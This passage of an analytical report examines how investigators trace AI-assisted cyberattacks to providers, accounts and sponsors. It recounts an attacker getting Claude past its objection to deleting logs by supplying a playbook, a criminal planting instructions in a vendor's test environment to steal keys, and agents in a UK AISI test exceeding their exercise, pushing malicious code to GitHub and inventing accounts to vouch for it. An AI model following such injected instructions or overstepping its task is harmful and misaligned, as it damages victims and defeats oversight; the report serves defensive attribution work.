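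Anthropic published indicators of compromise this time. Microsoft's list has four domains, six IP addresses and two file hashes, each with the date Microsoft first saw it. The earliest is a server address from 27 February 2026, the month Microsoft says the group's AI-assisted phishing began. Defenders can search their logs for these traces, and security firms can compare them with groups they already track, which they couldn't do for GTG-1002. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's report, and contrasts its indicators and in-depth analysis with OpenAI's reporting.

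The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) calls GTG-20006 "a Russian state-sponsored threat actor" without qualification. That may well be true, but it is firmer than Anthropic's own sentence about Midnight Blizzard. Analysts who later cite both that article and Anthropic's could easily count one finding twice.

### GTG-10007 and the students in Hunan

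GTG-10007 is the espionage group that included the two undergraduates in Hunan. Anthropic knew much more about its members than about any organisation behind them. It reported that the operators spoke Chinese and were "likely residing in Changsha", the capital of Hunan. The two students were in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was looking for an offensive cyber job at another, QiAnXin.

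Anthropic didn't explain how it knew any of this. Claude isn't officially available in China, so users there probably connect through a proxy or VPN, and their network addresses would be a poor guide to where they live. The details about the students are the sort that people give a chatbot when they ask for help with a CV or interview practice. If that was the source, the identification could be very reliable, because users have little reason to invent a career when asking for that kind of help. But it could be wrong if several people shared an account, or if a user was editing a friend's CV. Anthropic applied the word "likely" only to the city, not to its identification of the two students.

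The company did not match the group to any outside report or known threat actor. It presumably relied on its own detailed logs. The group targeted about 50 organisations worldwide, took bulk student data from an education-technology company and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also searched continuously for flaws in security products, and in one month found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment.

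Anthropic called this a "sustained espionage operation", a label that doesn't identify a sponsor. But some of the work looks like a service for a government. The group scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. It also ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect public material, including from US military and government websites. Another workflow scored and summarised the results in the style of intelligence reports and delivered them to a distribution portal, which suggests the group expected someone to read them.

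Other facts fit that explanation badly. According to Anthropic, the operators' manual intrusions targeted only victims inside China, and the foreign targets came up in the AI workflows. A foreign intelligence service would have little obvious reason to focus its hackers on Chinese companies, but criminals might do so, as might students practising on nearby targets. The operators also kept the exploits they developed in a private collection, which they could have used for the state, sold, or shown to an employer such as QiAnXin.

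The students could have worked for a government contractor, for themselves, or for both at different times. Their enrolment and job interviews don't help much to show which, because a contractor might recruit people like them. Anthropic's records might show who paid for the accounts or who logged in to the portal, but the company published nothing about either.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* simplifies this case too, attributing the exploit research to "two Chinese undergraduates". Anthropic had described a larger team and had identified two of its members.

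### How the links compare

The ratings below concern only the evidence that each company and its outside sources made public. Either company may have better evidence that it kept private.

| Accounts | Link to a real intrusion | Link to a group that others track | Link to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Chinese-language cluster | Moderate | Fairly strong for at least one account, unclear for the rest | Weak |
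| OpenAI's Korean-language cluster | Weak | Weak to moderate | OpenAI made no attribution |
| GTG-1002 | Detailed, but outsiders can't check it | None published | High confidence, but little public evidence |
| GTG-20006 | Strong | Strong | Strong for Russia, moderate for the SVR |
| GTG-10007 | Detailed, but outsiders can't check it | None published | Anthropic named no sponsor |

GTG-20006 has the strongest link because several companies found traces of what appears to be the same campaign on victims' networks or in malware samples. OpenAI's Chinese-language cluster has the second strongest, largely because of one email address. If that address had turned out to belong to a hijacked mailbox, the case would look much more like the Korean one.

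GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 are harder to classify. In both campaigns, Anthropic could watch an agent carry out attacks, which is better evidence of an intrusion than anything OpenAI published. But neither company named a victim in any of these cases, so a victim would have to come forward to confirm the account. For now, almost all the public evidence that these two campaigns happened comes from Anthropic.

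How confident the companies sound is a poor guide to how strong the published evidence is. Anthropic made its firmest claim about a government in the GTG-1002 case, for which it published the least evidence that outsiders could check. It was more cautious about GTG-20006, even though Microsoft had already published a detailed technical account and 12 indicators for that case.

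## What can investigators learn about AI use from the attack side?

Investigators who start from an intrusion, a piece of malware or an attacker's server can often establish that the attacker used AI, and sometimes which provider. They rarely identify a person, and their evidence about sponsors is mostly unrelated to AI.

### A zero-day that looked machine-written

A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. It was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular open-source system administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google worked with the tool's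 maker to disrupt the plan, and may have done so before anyone used the exploit.

Google had "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It pointed to the script's many teaching comments, detailed help menus, neat textbook layout and a severity score the model apparently made up.

These features are good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script. A criminal has little reason to explain each function as if to a student, and nobody could have looked up an official severity score for a flaw that nobody had reported. But a person could have written a working exploit and then asked a model to tidy it up, or started from a public template that someone else had made with AI. A person might also invent a severity score to impress potential partners, and an attacker could copy the whole style to mislead investigators.

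Showing that a model found the flaw is harder. Google argues that models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. The tool's developer had hard-coded an exception that contradicted the two-factor rule. Using the exception doesn't crash anything, so conventional testing tools tend to miss such mistakes. A model can detect the contradiction by inferring from the code what the developer intended. AI discovery is therefore plausible, but people find logic errors too, and the comments in the finished script are not evidence of whether a person or a model found this one.

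Google did not believe the attacker had used its own model, Gemini, and it did not name another. Code style is a poor guide to the provider because developers train their models on much of the same public code, and several companies may sell access to one model. The user's instructions also shape the code. For *VoidLink* (2026), Check Point Research gave an AI coding tool the design documents for a piece of malware, and the tool wrote code that resembled the original in structure and content. The researchers noted that the choice of model still affects the style, but that the style varies less when the instructions are detailed.

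Some comments are more revealing because they undermine the attacker's attempt to hide malicious code. Google found a malware family called CANFAIL in attacks on Ukrainian organisations by suspected Russia-linked groups. Its comments identify blocks of code that are never used. The attacker had probably asked a model for filler to hide the malicious part, since a person writing filler by hand would be unlikely to label it. Another family, LONGSTREAM, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, but a simple script could also produce such repetitive filler.

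### Malware that calls a model

Some malware queries an AI model while running on the victim's machine and acts on the reply. Analysts can find the AI service's address, and often the prompt, in the malware itself, so they rarely dispute whether AI was involved or which company received the requests.

Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, reported one of the first examples, LAMEHUG, on 17 July 2025. According to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025), it arrived in emails to executive government authorities. The malware called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* quotes its two prompts. One asked for a line of commands to gather details of the computer and its network, and the other for a command to copy the user's documents into one folder. The malware ran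 the commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers' servers.

An investigator would start with Hugging Face, which received the requests, rather than with Alibaba. Cato Networks (2025) concluded that the attackers had used about 270 Hugging Face API keys. But Fishbein (2026) reports in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* that analysts had seen no embedded key. Cato and those analysts may have examined different variants, since CERT-UA found three. If Cato is right, Hugging Face could look up the account behind each key, but a free account requires little more than a disposable email address.

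CERT-UA attributed LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, the Russian group associated with the GRU. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA didn't give its reasons. Nothing in the two prompts would distinguish a Russian officer from anyone else stealing documents.

The PROMPTFLUX malware uses Gemini to rewrite its own code between runs. It contains a fixed API key that Google can trace to an account, although Fishbein says it is unclear where the attackers got the key.

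PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor first identified by the security firm ESET, leaves a weaker trail. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns where to tap or swipe. The malware comes with a default key, but the operators can send a new one at any time through the channel they use to control it. A copy of the malware therefore contains only the first key, and investigators would need an infected phone, its network traffic or the attackers' control server to get later ones. Google says it disabled the "assets" behind PROMPTSPY but doesn't say how many accounts that meant or whose they were.

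PROMPTSPY's basic instructions to the model are part of the program, so they stay the same when the attacker changes the API key. Google could therefore search for that text in whatever requests it still had, whichever account sent them. This works less well when the prompt looks innocent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that asks Gemini for C# code and uses it to download and run a second program. Google thought that people who didn't know where the prompt came from would be unlikely to consider it malicious. A classifier would probably have let it through, and a provider that only stores flagged prompts would then have no copy of it to search.

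Analysts can also look for keys in bulk. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different AI keys. They then looked for embedded prompts and used a small model to judge which seemed malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware that calls a model.

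A key in an uploaded file by itself is weak evidence of an attack. In a smaller search, Fishbein found 647 keys, mostly in Android apps, where developers often leave them by mistake. Only three still worked, which led her to suspect that providers scan VirusTotal and cancel their own keys. A cancelled key can still identify an account if the provider keeps a record of who received it. But anyone who downloads the file can copy a live key, so requests made with it after the upload may not come from the attacker.

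Other malware carries no key. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used package for building software. Wiz reports that these versions tried to use Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q tools to search victims' computers for cryptocurrency wallets and other files. The tools were already on those computers, so a provider that traced the requests would have found the victims.

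### SesameOp

Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes the clearest public case of an API key leading investigators to an account. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders were investigating attackers who had been inside an organisation's network for several months. The responders found a backdoor, which they named SesameOp, with an OpenAI API key in its settings.

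The backdoor exchanged messages with the attackers through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom chatbots. It logged in with the key and checked the list of assistants in the account. If an assistant's description was "SLEEP", the backdoor waited. If it was "Payload", the backdoor fetched an encrypted message, deleted it from the account and ran the commands inside. It then posted the encrypted results as a new message and created an assistant marked "Result" so the attackers knew to collect them.

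Microsoft gave its findings to OpenAI, which identified the key and disabled it along with the account. This order of events suggests that OpenAI hadn't noticed the account before. It would have been hard to notice, because the messages were encrypted and the account had made only limited API calls. OpenAI's review confirmed that the account hadn't otherwise used any of its models. The investigators had traced the attack to an account at an AI provider, but the attackers had apparently not used AI at all. Microsoft thought the aim was espionage but named no group.

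The account might also have revealed other victims. SesameOp labelled its entries with each infected machine's name, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. Neither company said whether OpenAI had found any other machines there.

This case shows responders that traffic to an AI service is not proof of AI use. Microsoft offers its customers a query that lists which programs on their computers contact OpenAI's API, and an unfamiliar program on that list is worth investigating. But the program may be using the service only to pass messages, as SesameOp did. Akamai has since found malware whose traffic imitates requests to a model so that it blends in with a company's ordinary AI use.

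### Attackers' exposed servers

The most detailed evidence comes from attackers who left their own files open to the internet. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, explains that tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a log of prompts on the machine where they run. Anyone who finds that machine may be able to read the conversations, even if the provider has deleted its copy. Talos collected many such logs for a study in August 2026. Hackers had exposed them by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

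**The Mexican government.** Gambit Security found long Claude conversations about breaking into Mexican government systems while testing new ways to watch hackers online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacks began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. Gambit said the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. It put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

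The conversations also showed how the attacker got Claude to help. The attacker claimed to be looking for security flaws for a reward, but Claude objected when told to delete logs. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, and Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks. When Claude got stuck, the attacker asked ChatGPT for help with tasks such as moving between machines.

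Anthropic banned the attacker's accounts and seems to have learned of them from Gambit, since its representative spoke of investigating Gambit's claims. It is less clear how OpenAI learned of the attacker. The company said it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models and that the models had refused, but it also thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Its claim of refusal seems to conflict with Gambit's account of the advice ChatGPT gave, although the model may have refused some requests and answered others.

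Two of the alleged victims disagreed with Gambit as well. The electoral institute said it had found no breach in recent months, and Jalisco's state government denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Either could have missed an intrusion or preferred not to admit one. But an attacker's files can also overstate what happened, especially if a model wrote the progress reports. Talos describes a bulk-mail operator whose AI-built system repeatedly produced implausible delivery figures, which the operator had to challenge. The output of a command run inside a victim's network is much better evidence than a model's summary of the attack, and the victim's logs are the best check on both.

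**FortiGate firewalls.** The week before Gambit published, Amazon's researchers reported on a Russian-speaking attacker who had got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* dates the campaign to between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker guessed weak passwords on login pages that owners had left open to the internet. During routine threat research, Amazon found the attacker's server, which held AI-generated attack plans, victims' firewall settings and the source code of the attacker's tools.

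The files showed that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers, which Amazon didn't name. In one case the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network, including hostnames and working passwords, and asked how to get into more machines. If the provider kept that request, it could match the request to the victim with very little doubt. Amazon said it shared indicators with "relevant partners", but didn't say whether these included the AI providers or whether any of those providers had already noticed the attacker's account. Amazon didn't see its own infrastructure involved, so the attacker probably didn't reach the models through Amazon Bedrock.

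Check Point's VoidLink case began with malware for attacking Linux and cloud systems. The developer had copied files from TRAE SOLO, an AI coding assistant, to a server and left the folder open. The files included instructions in Chinese and a plan for three teams to work for up to 30 weeks. But according to the timestamps, the earliest plan was from 27 November 2025, and by 4 December the malware worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that one person had probably directed a model to write nearly all of it.

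This is the best public evidence of AI-written malware, but Check Point named no victim, so there was no intrusion to match to a provider's misuse records. It also didn't identify the developer's account or the model TRAE had used, or say whether any provider had noticed the activity.

The table shows how far each investigation got with the four attribution questions.

| Case | Did the attacker use AI? | Provider | Account | Person | Sponsor |
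|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 zero-day | Very probably, from style | Unknown, probably not Google | No | No | Criminals, no sponsor named |
| LAMEHUG | Yes | Hugging Face | None published | No | APT28, moderate confidence |
| PROMPTSPY | Yes | Google | Google disabled unspecified "assets" | No | No |
| SesameOp | Apparently not | OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| Mexican government | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, and both banned accounts | No | Gambit doubts a foreign government |
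| FortiGate | Yes | At least two, unnamed | None published | Only language and likely motive | No known state link |
| VoidLink | Yes | TRAE, model unknown | None published | Probably one developer | No |

In at least one other case, recovered files did identify the attacker. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers at OALABS obtained more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions from a server the attacker had taken over. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* adds that the logs revealed the attacker's identity and location in Addis Ababa. The server probably belonged to another victim, so the network address in the providers' records would have been misleading.

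Investigators can learn something about the operator even without the conversations. In another of its cases, Talos had only the attacker's tools, their output and the files that set up the AI agent. One of those files listed 121 kinds of command that the agent could run without asking. Another contained notes in French and recorded that the user dictated in French, so Talos judged with medium confidence that the attacker spoke French.

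Finds like these became fairly common in 2026. In April, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) described an open server where an attacker had used Claude Code to help run an operation with over 900 successful exploits. In August, Gambit published Cursor logs from the Aurora ransomware operation. According to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*, the logs cover hands-on attacks inside ten organisations between 8 April and 21 May.

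All of these attackers made a mistake, so they are a poor sample of attackers who use AI. Amazon called the security of the attacker it studied "inadequate" and found that the attacker usually gave up when a target was well defended. A more careful attacker could use the same models and never appear in a study of exposed servers. Check Point asked how much other sophisticated malware people had built with AI without leaving any sign of it.

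### Detecting AI without the attacker's files

VoidLink also shows that investigators can miss AI use when they judge from the malware alone. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), the firm's researchers first thought several people had spent months on VoidLink because it was so well engineered. They changed their minds only when they saw the developer's files. The coding style that Google relied on for the zero-day was more obviously a model's, but a developer who gives a model strict coding rules, as VoidLink's did, may get code without those signs.

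Google, Amazon and Check Point published no error rates for their judgements. Google's "high confidence" describes how sure its analysts were. It doesn't mean they had tested their method on exploits of known origin. Such a test would need code by people, code by models, and code that people wrote and models then edited, which is probably the hardest kind to classify. Exposed servers could provide some of this code. Amazon saw signs of AI in its attacker's code, such as comments that only repeated a function's name and more work on formatting than on function. Amazon also had the attacker's AI-generated plans, so other analysts could try to classify the code without seeing the plans, then check their answers against them.

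Inferring AI use from an intruder's behaviour has similar problems. An agent can work faster than a person, but so can an ordinary script, and attackers were scanning the internet automatically long before language models. A better sign might be an intruder who repeatedly responds sensibly to unusual error messages within a second or two, although someone could have prepared those responses in advance.

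Honeypots, decoy systems built only to attract attackers, could make this easier to measure. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes building them to draw out AI agents, as a lasting source of data on how common such attacks are and what they aim for. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every visitor as suspicious. To help tell agents from people, the owner can also plant text that a model might obey and a person would ignore. To learn how often this test is wrong, researchers would have to send in their own agents and human testers, including agents told to act like people. A honeypot could show that an agent had visited, but its owner would usually not know which provider to ask about it.

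### Google's view of both sides

Google is unusual in both running Gemini and owning the incident-response firm Mandiant, and it draws on both for its reports. Its analysts can search Gemini's records for a prompt found in malware, or check whether a name from those records turns up in an attack. They don't have to persuade another company to answer or prove to it that they are genuine investigators.

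Google said in February 2026 that it had begun to see "direct and indirect links" between misuse of Gemini and real attacks. The best example is a group it calls UNC6418, which used Gemini to look for sensitive login details and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The match is strong evidence of a link because it covers the whole list and the searches came first, though Google didn't say how long the list was. A single matching address could be a coincidence if its owner is well known.

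The link was looser for Temp.HEX, a group based in China that used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on particular people, including some in Pakistan. Google didn't see the group attack those people, but later saw it include similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign. That fits the group's earlier research, but could also reflect a long-standing interest in the country.

Even Google can be much less sure when it finds no match in its records than when it finds one. It didn't explain why it thought the zero-day's author hadn't used Gemini. If it searched its records for the script, it could have missed a match, because it doesn't store every prompt from its business customers. It also can't search another company's records. The attackers in the Mexican and FortiGate cases each used two providers, so a company that owned one of the models and investigated the break-ins would still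 have lacked the other provider's records.

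## Why is the account holder often not the attacker?

A match leads investigators to an account, and the provider's records show who opened it. That person or company may have had nothing to do with the attack, because criminals steal access to AI models or buy it from resellers. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need an account.

### Stolen keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with the software companies that serve them. Anthropic, which tracks this person as GTG-50029, counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist got inside at least 14. One campaign-management platform lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

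Anthropic says that stealing a customer's key gives an attacker free computing, something to sell, and cover, because investigators at first attribute the activity to the key's owner. Banning the account cuts off a customer whose only mistake was leaving a key exposed, and police who start with the billing address will find that customer instead of the attacker. But the owner can help investigators, since it knows which requests were its own and where it had stored the key.

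Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, stole AI keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. If the retailer's responders had traced the attack to that key, they would have found an account holder who was another victim of the same attackers.

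GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, planted instructions that made an AI vendor's automated test environment hand over the vendor's keys for several providers. The attacker's tools then switched automatically to the stolen keys. The attacks on the vendor continued, so the vendor was apparently paying for the AI use behind them. A later campaign from the same infrastructure targeted about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

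The switch could also help an investigator. If work on a target stops on one account and resumes on another minutes later, the provider can link the two, and the first account may be closer to the attacker. Anthropic doesn't say whether it linked accounts this way.

If the attacker in the freight case had used a stolen key, the script and the 31 machine names would still tie the account to the break-in just as strongly. But the payment card on the account might belong to a dental-software firm whose developer had left the key in a phone app, and a hurried analyst could name that firm as the attacker.

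It is unclear how many attackers work this way, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, but many people are looking for free access. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security firm GreyNoise put a decoy AI system online and logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Some attackers were testing whether badly configured systems would let them use OpenAI's models, Gemini and others. These sessions were attempts rather than thefts, and one automated scanner can make thousands of attempts.

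### Resellers, relays and VPNs

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so resellers known as "transfer stations" sell access to it there. They open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, often add stolen keys, and send customers' requests through the shared pool. Many strangers can therefore use the same account, and any one customer's work may be spread over dozens of accounts.

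Pooling also makes it easy to mistakenly group separate actors into one activity cluster. Anthropic attributed a large pool of fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, but some of those accounts were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who assumed that shared infrastructure meant a single actor would have treated the three companies as one.

Some attackers run their own pools of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC5673, a China-linked group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, use relay software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another China-linked group, UNC6201, tried a tool that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google says providers can detect such relays from network data. Investigators may still need the relay's own logs to find out who sent a particular request. Some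 resellers keep their customers' conversations to sell to AI companies as training data.

Users may not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days without telling the customers. It did this through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and believed they were using Kimi. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also forwarded some of its customers' requests. Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders can't check its records. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who chose a Chinese model to stay out of American companies' logs could still have been recorded in them, under a fake customer's name.

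Responders can also mistakenly link activity to a provider whose model wasn't used. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model, and also stole its customers' Anthropic logins. Responders who found one of those customers' servers might see Claude in the settings and ask Anthropic for conversations it never received.

Analysts can often recognise a VPN company's address, but an ordinary home or mobile address looks more trustworthy. Google saw APT27, another China-linked group, use Gemini to develop software that probably managed a network of relays, including routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices. The software was set to pass traffic through three relays, and the last would probably make it appear to come from a residential address. A provider that looked up that address might find an ordinary subscriber.

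Identity checks make it harder for attackers to use accounts held by other people, but they don't prove who is using an account. Anthropic can require a check when it suspects resale or a connection from an unsupported country. However, GTG-50020 got victims to complete real identity checks for services it wanted to access, then took over their verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't report anyone using this method to get a Claude account.

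### Operations split across several models

Even a provider that has identified the right account may see only part of an operation. The clearest example is an influence operation in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI had seen the plan and the report but almost none of the work in between. It found the campaign's hashtag and memes online, but the memes didn't appear to come from its models.

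If the user had taken the report elsewhere too, OpenAI would have known only about a refused request. A refusal in a provider's logs is therefore weak evidence that an attack didn't happen.

Unit 42 found a similar split in hacking. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attacker as a Chinese speaker who targeted Asian organisations. The attacker had set up four AI coding tools. Claude Code and Codex connected through a third-party proxy, which Unit 42 thought was meant to make them harder to trace, while DeepSeek and Qwen connected directly. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have seen the proxy's address, and the Chinese services may have seen the attacker's. Unit 42 could see the whole setup because it had the attacker's configuration, but it couldn't verify how much the attacker had used at least one of the tools.

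Splitting the work between providers can also make each part look harmless. One provider might see someone debugging a scanner, and another might see someone summarising a customer database. Neither has a strong reason to investigate, and if both do, they may report the same attacker as two separate cases. It helps when providers share what they find, as Anthropic did when it passed its findings on a dating-app fraud to other AI companies because the fraud had also used their models.

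### Open-weight models

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, investigators have to rely on the attacker's machine or on traces left with the victim. But many people use DeepSeek's open-weight models through DeepSeek's own service, as the attacker Unit 42 described apparently did, and LAMEHUG sent its requests to Qwen through Hugging Face. In those cases a company did receive the requests, but it may not have kept them, and a Chinese company might not give them to foreign investigators.

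Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. That suggests these groups rely on AI a good deal, but it doesn't suggest that they run it privately. The increase could also have other causes, such as new targets or more staff.

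The best direct evidence of private use comes from the law-enforcement user in OpenAI's report. The user's status reports described AI models running on the operation's own machines, and one monthly report named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but an official writing an internal report had little obvious reason to invent the software names. However, the work was propaganda and harassment rather than intrusion.

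Open-weight models have become good enough to be useful in attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models.

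In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an argument he had made a few weeks earlier, that there was little public evidence of much change even though GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month. By the end of October, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures had made him "nervous" about that view, though he largely stood by it. His argument is reasonable as a claim about total harm, since victims notice break-ins whichever model the attacker used. But it is a much weaker guide to how many attackers use open-weight models, because private use is so hard to see.

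Attackers' exposed servers are a better source on how many attackers run models privately, because that evidence doesn't depend on any provider's logs. Most of the well-documented servers from 2026 contained evidence of commercial services such as Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor, so many attackers still seem to prefer the stronger commercial models despite the risk of a ban. But exposed servers show only careless attackers, and the true share running models privately is unknown.

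### Planted clues

Attackers were misleading investigators long before they had language models. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Cisco Talos listed clues that pointed to different groups. The malware shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by the Chinese group APT3, but both drew on the same public program. Olympic Destroyer also wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as did malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Descriptions of that Lazarus malware were public, so anyone could have copied the method.

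The Rich header looked like a much stronger clue. Microsoft's software for building Windows programs adds this hidden record of the tools that made each one. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus sample. But analysts at the security firm Kaspersky reported on its Securelist site that the header didn't match the program. The header was for a program built with Visual Studio 6, from the 1990s, while the code had clearly been built with the 2010 version. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus file. The analysts then found another version of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the hotels, with a genuine header. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to fake it.

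In October 2020, the US Department of Justice announced charges against six officers of Russia's GRU over Olympic Destroyer and other malware. If the indictment is right, the clue planted in Olympic Destroyer pointed to the wrong country.

The exact match in this case was forged, which shows the risk of relying on a single trace. Kaspersky exposed the forgery by checking whether the trace fitted the rest of the evidence, and analysts can check AI records the same way. An attacker could plant a nickname or a few prompts in another language, but would find it harder to keep up the deception through weeks of debugging. A provider with the full conversation therefore has a better chance of detecting it than a responder with one file.

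### Skill as a clue

Anthropic argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In its best example, GTG-50029, a hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and used Claude to develop and debug the attack in one session. The same person built a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. Investigators who saw this work a few years ago might reasonably have looked for a funded team.

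Anthropic's argument is a judgement from a few chosen cases rather than a measurement. But Check Point made this mistake with VoidLink when it attributed one developer's work to a team. Crude tools were never very good evidence that an attacker wasn't a government either, since a government can use them when they are enough.

Anthropic suggests looking at intent instead. Spies read diplomats' mail, criminals demand money, and the hacktivist published names. This approach is sensible, but a government can pose as a hacktivist or steal money to look like a criminal gang, so investigators still need to ask who benefited.

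### When no person planned the attack

In July 2026, an AI agent attacked a real software project with no human attacker behind it. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the attack, which happened during a test of whether AI agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, invented people to vouch for it, and used the anonymity network Tor. AISI found no resulting harm.

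SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and argued with two accounts that defended it. He didn't realise that both were AI, and their replies made him doubt his conclusion. The agent had mistaken the project for a way into its exercise.

A perfect match between the attack and an AI provider's records would have led Demir to a government laboratory whose staff hadn't ordered the attack and didn't know about it, though he had good reason to look for a criminal with several fake accounts. There were similar cases that summer. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic described a separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library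 of Python software. In cases like these, investigators need to find out who was running the agent and what they had told it to do.

### What attackers give away

A stolen key hides who is paying, and a VPN hides where the user is, but the attacker still has to tell the model what to do, and those instructions can help identify them. The ShinyHunters affiliate known as "frkoo" used a victim's key to keep working on their own online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic also connected frkoo to two other aliases, and frkoo exposed the address of a server they were using.

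Another affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also extorted. If that is true, the bounty platform's payment records might be more useful than the AI account's.

Conversations can also reveal details about the organisation a user works for. The law-enforcement user told ChatGPT that 300 people in one province were working on influence operations. OpenAI couldn't verify the number, but it could check some of the user's other claims. For example, the user described a website that published dissidents' personal details, and OpenAI had already linked that site to a Chinese operation in 2024. In another case, someone who worked for a scam operation in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", which network logs would not have shown.

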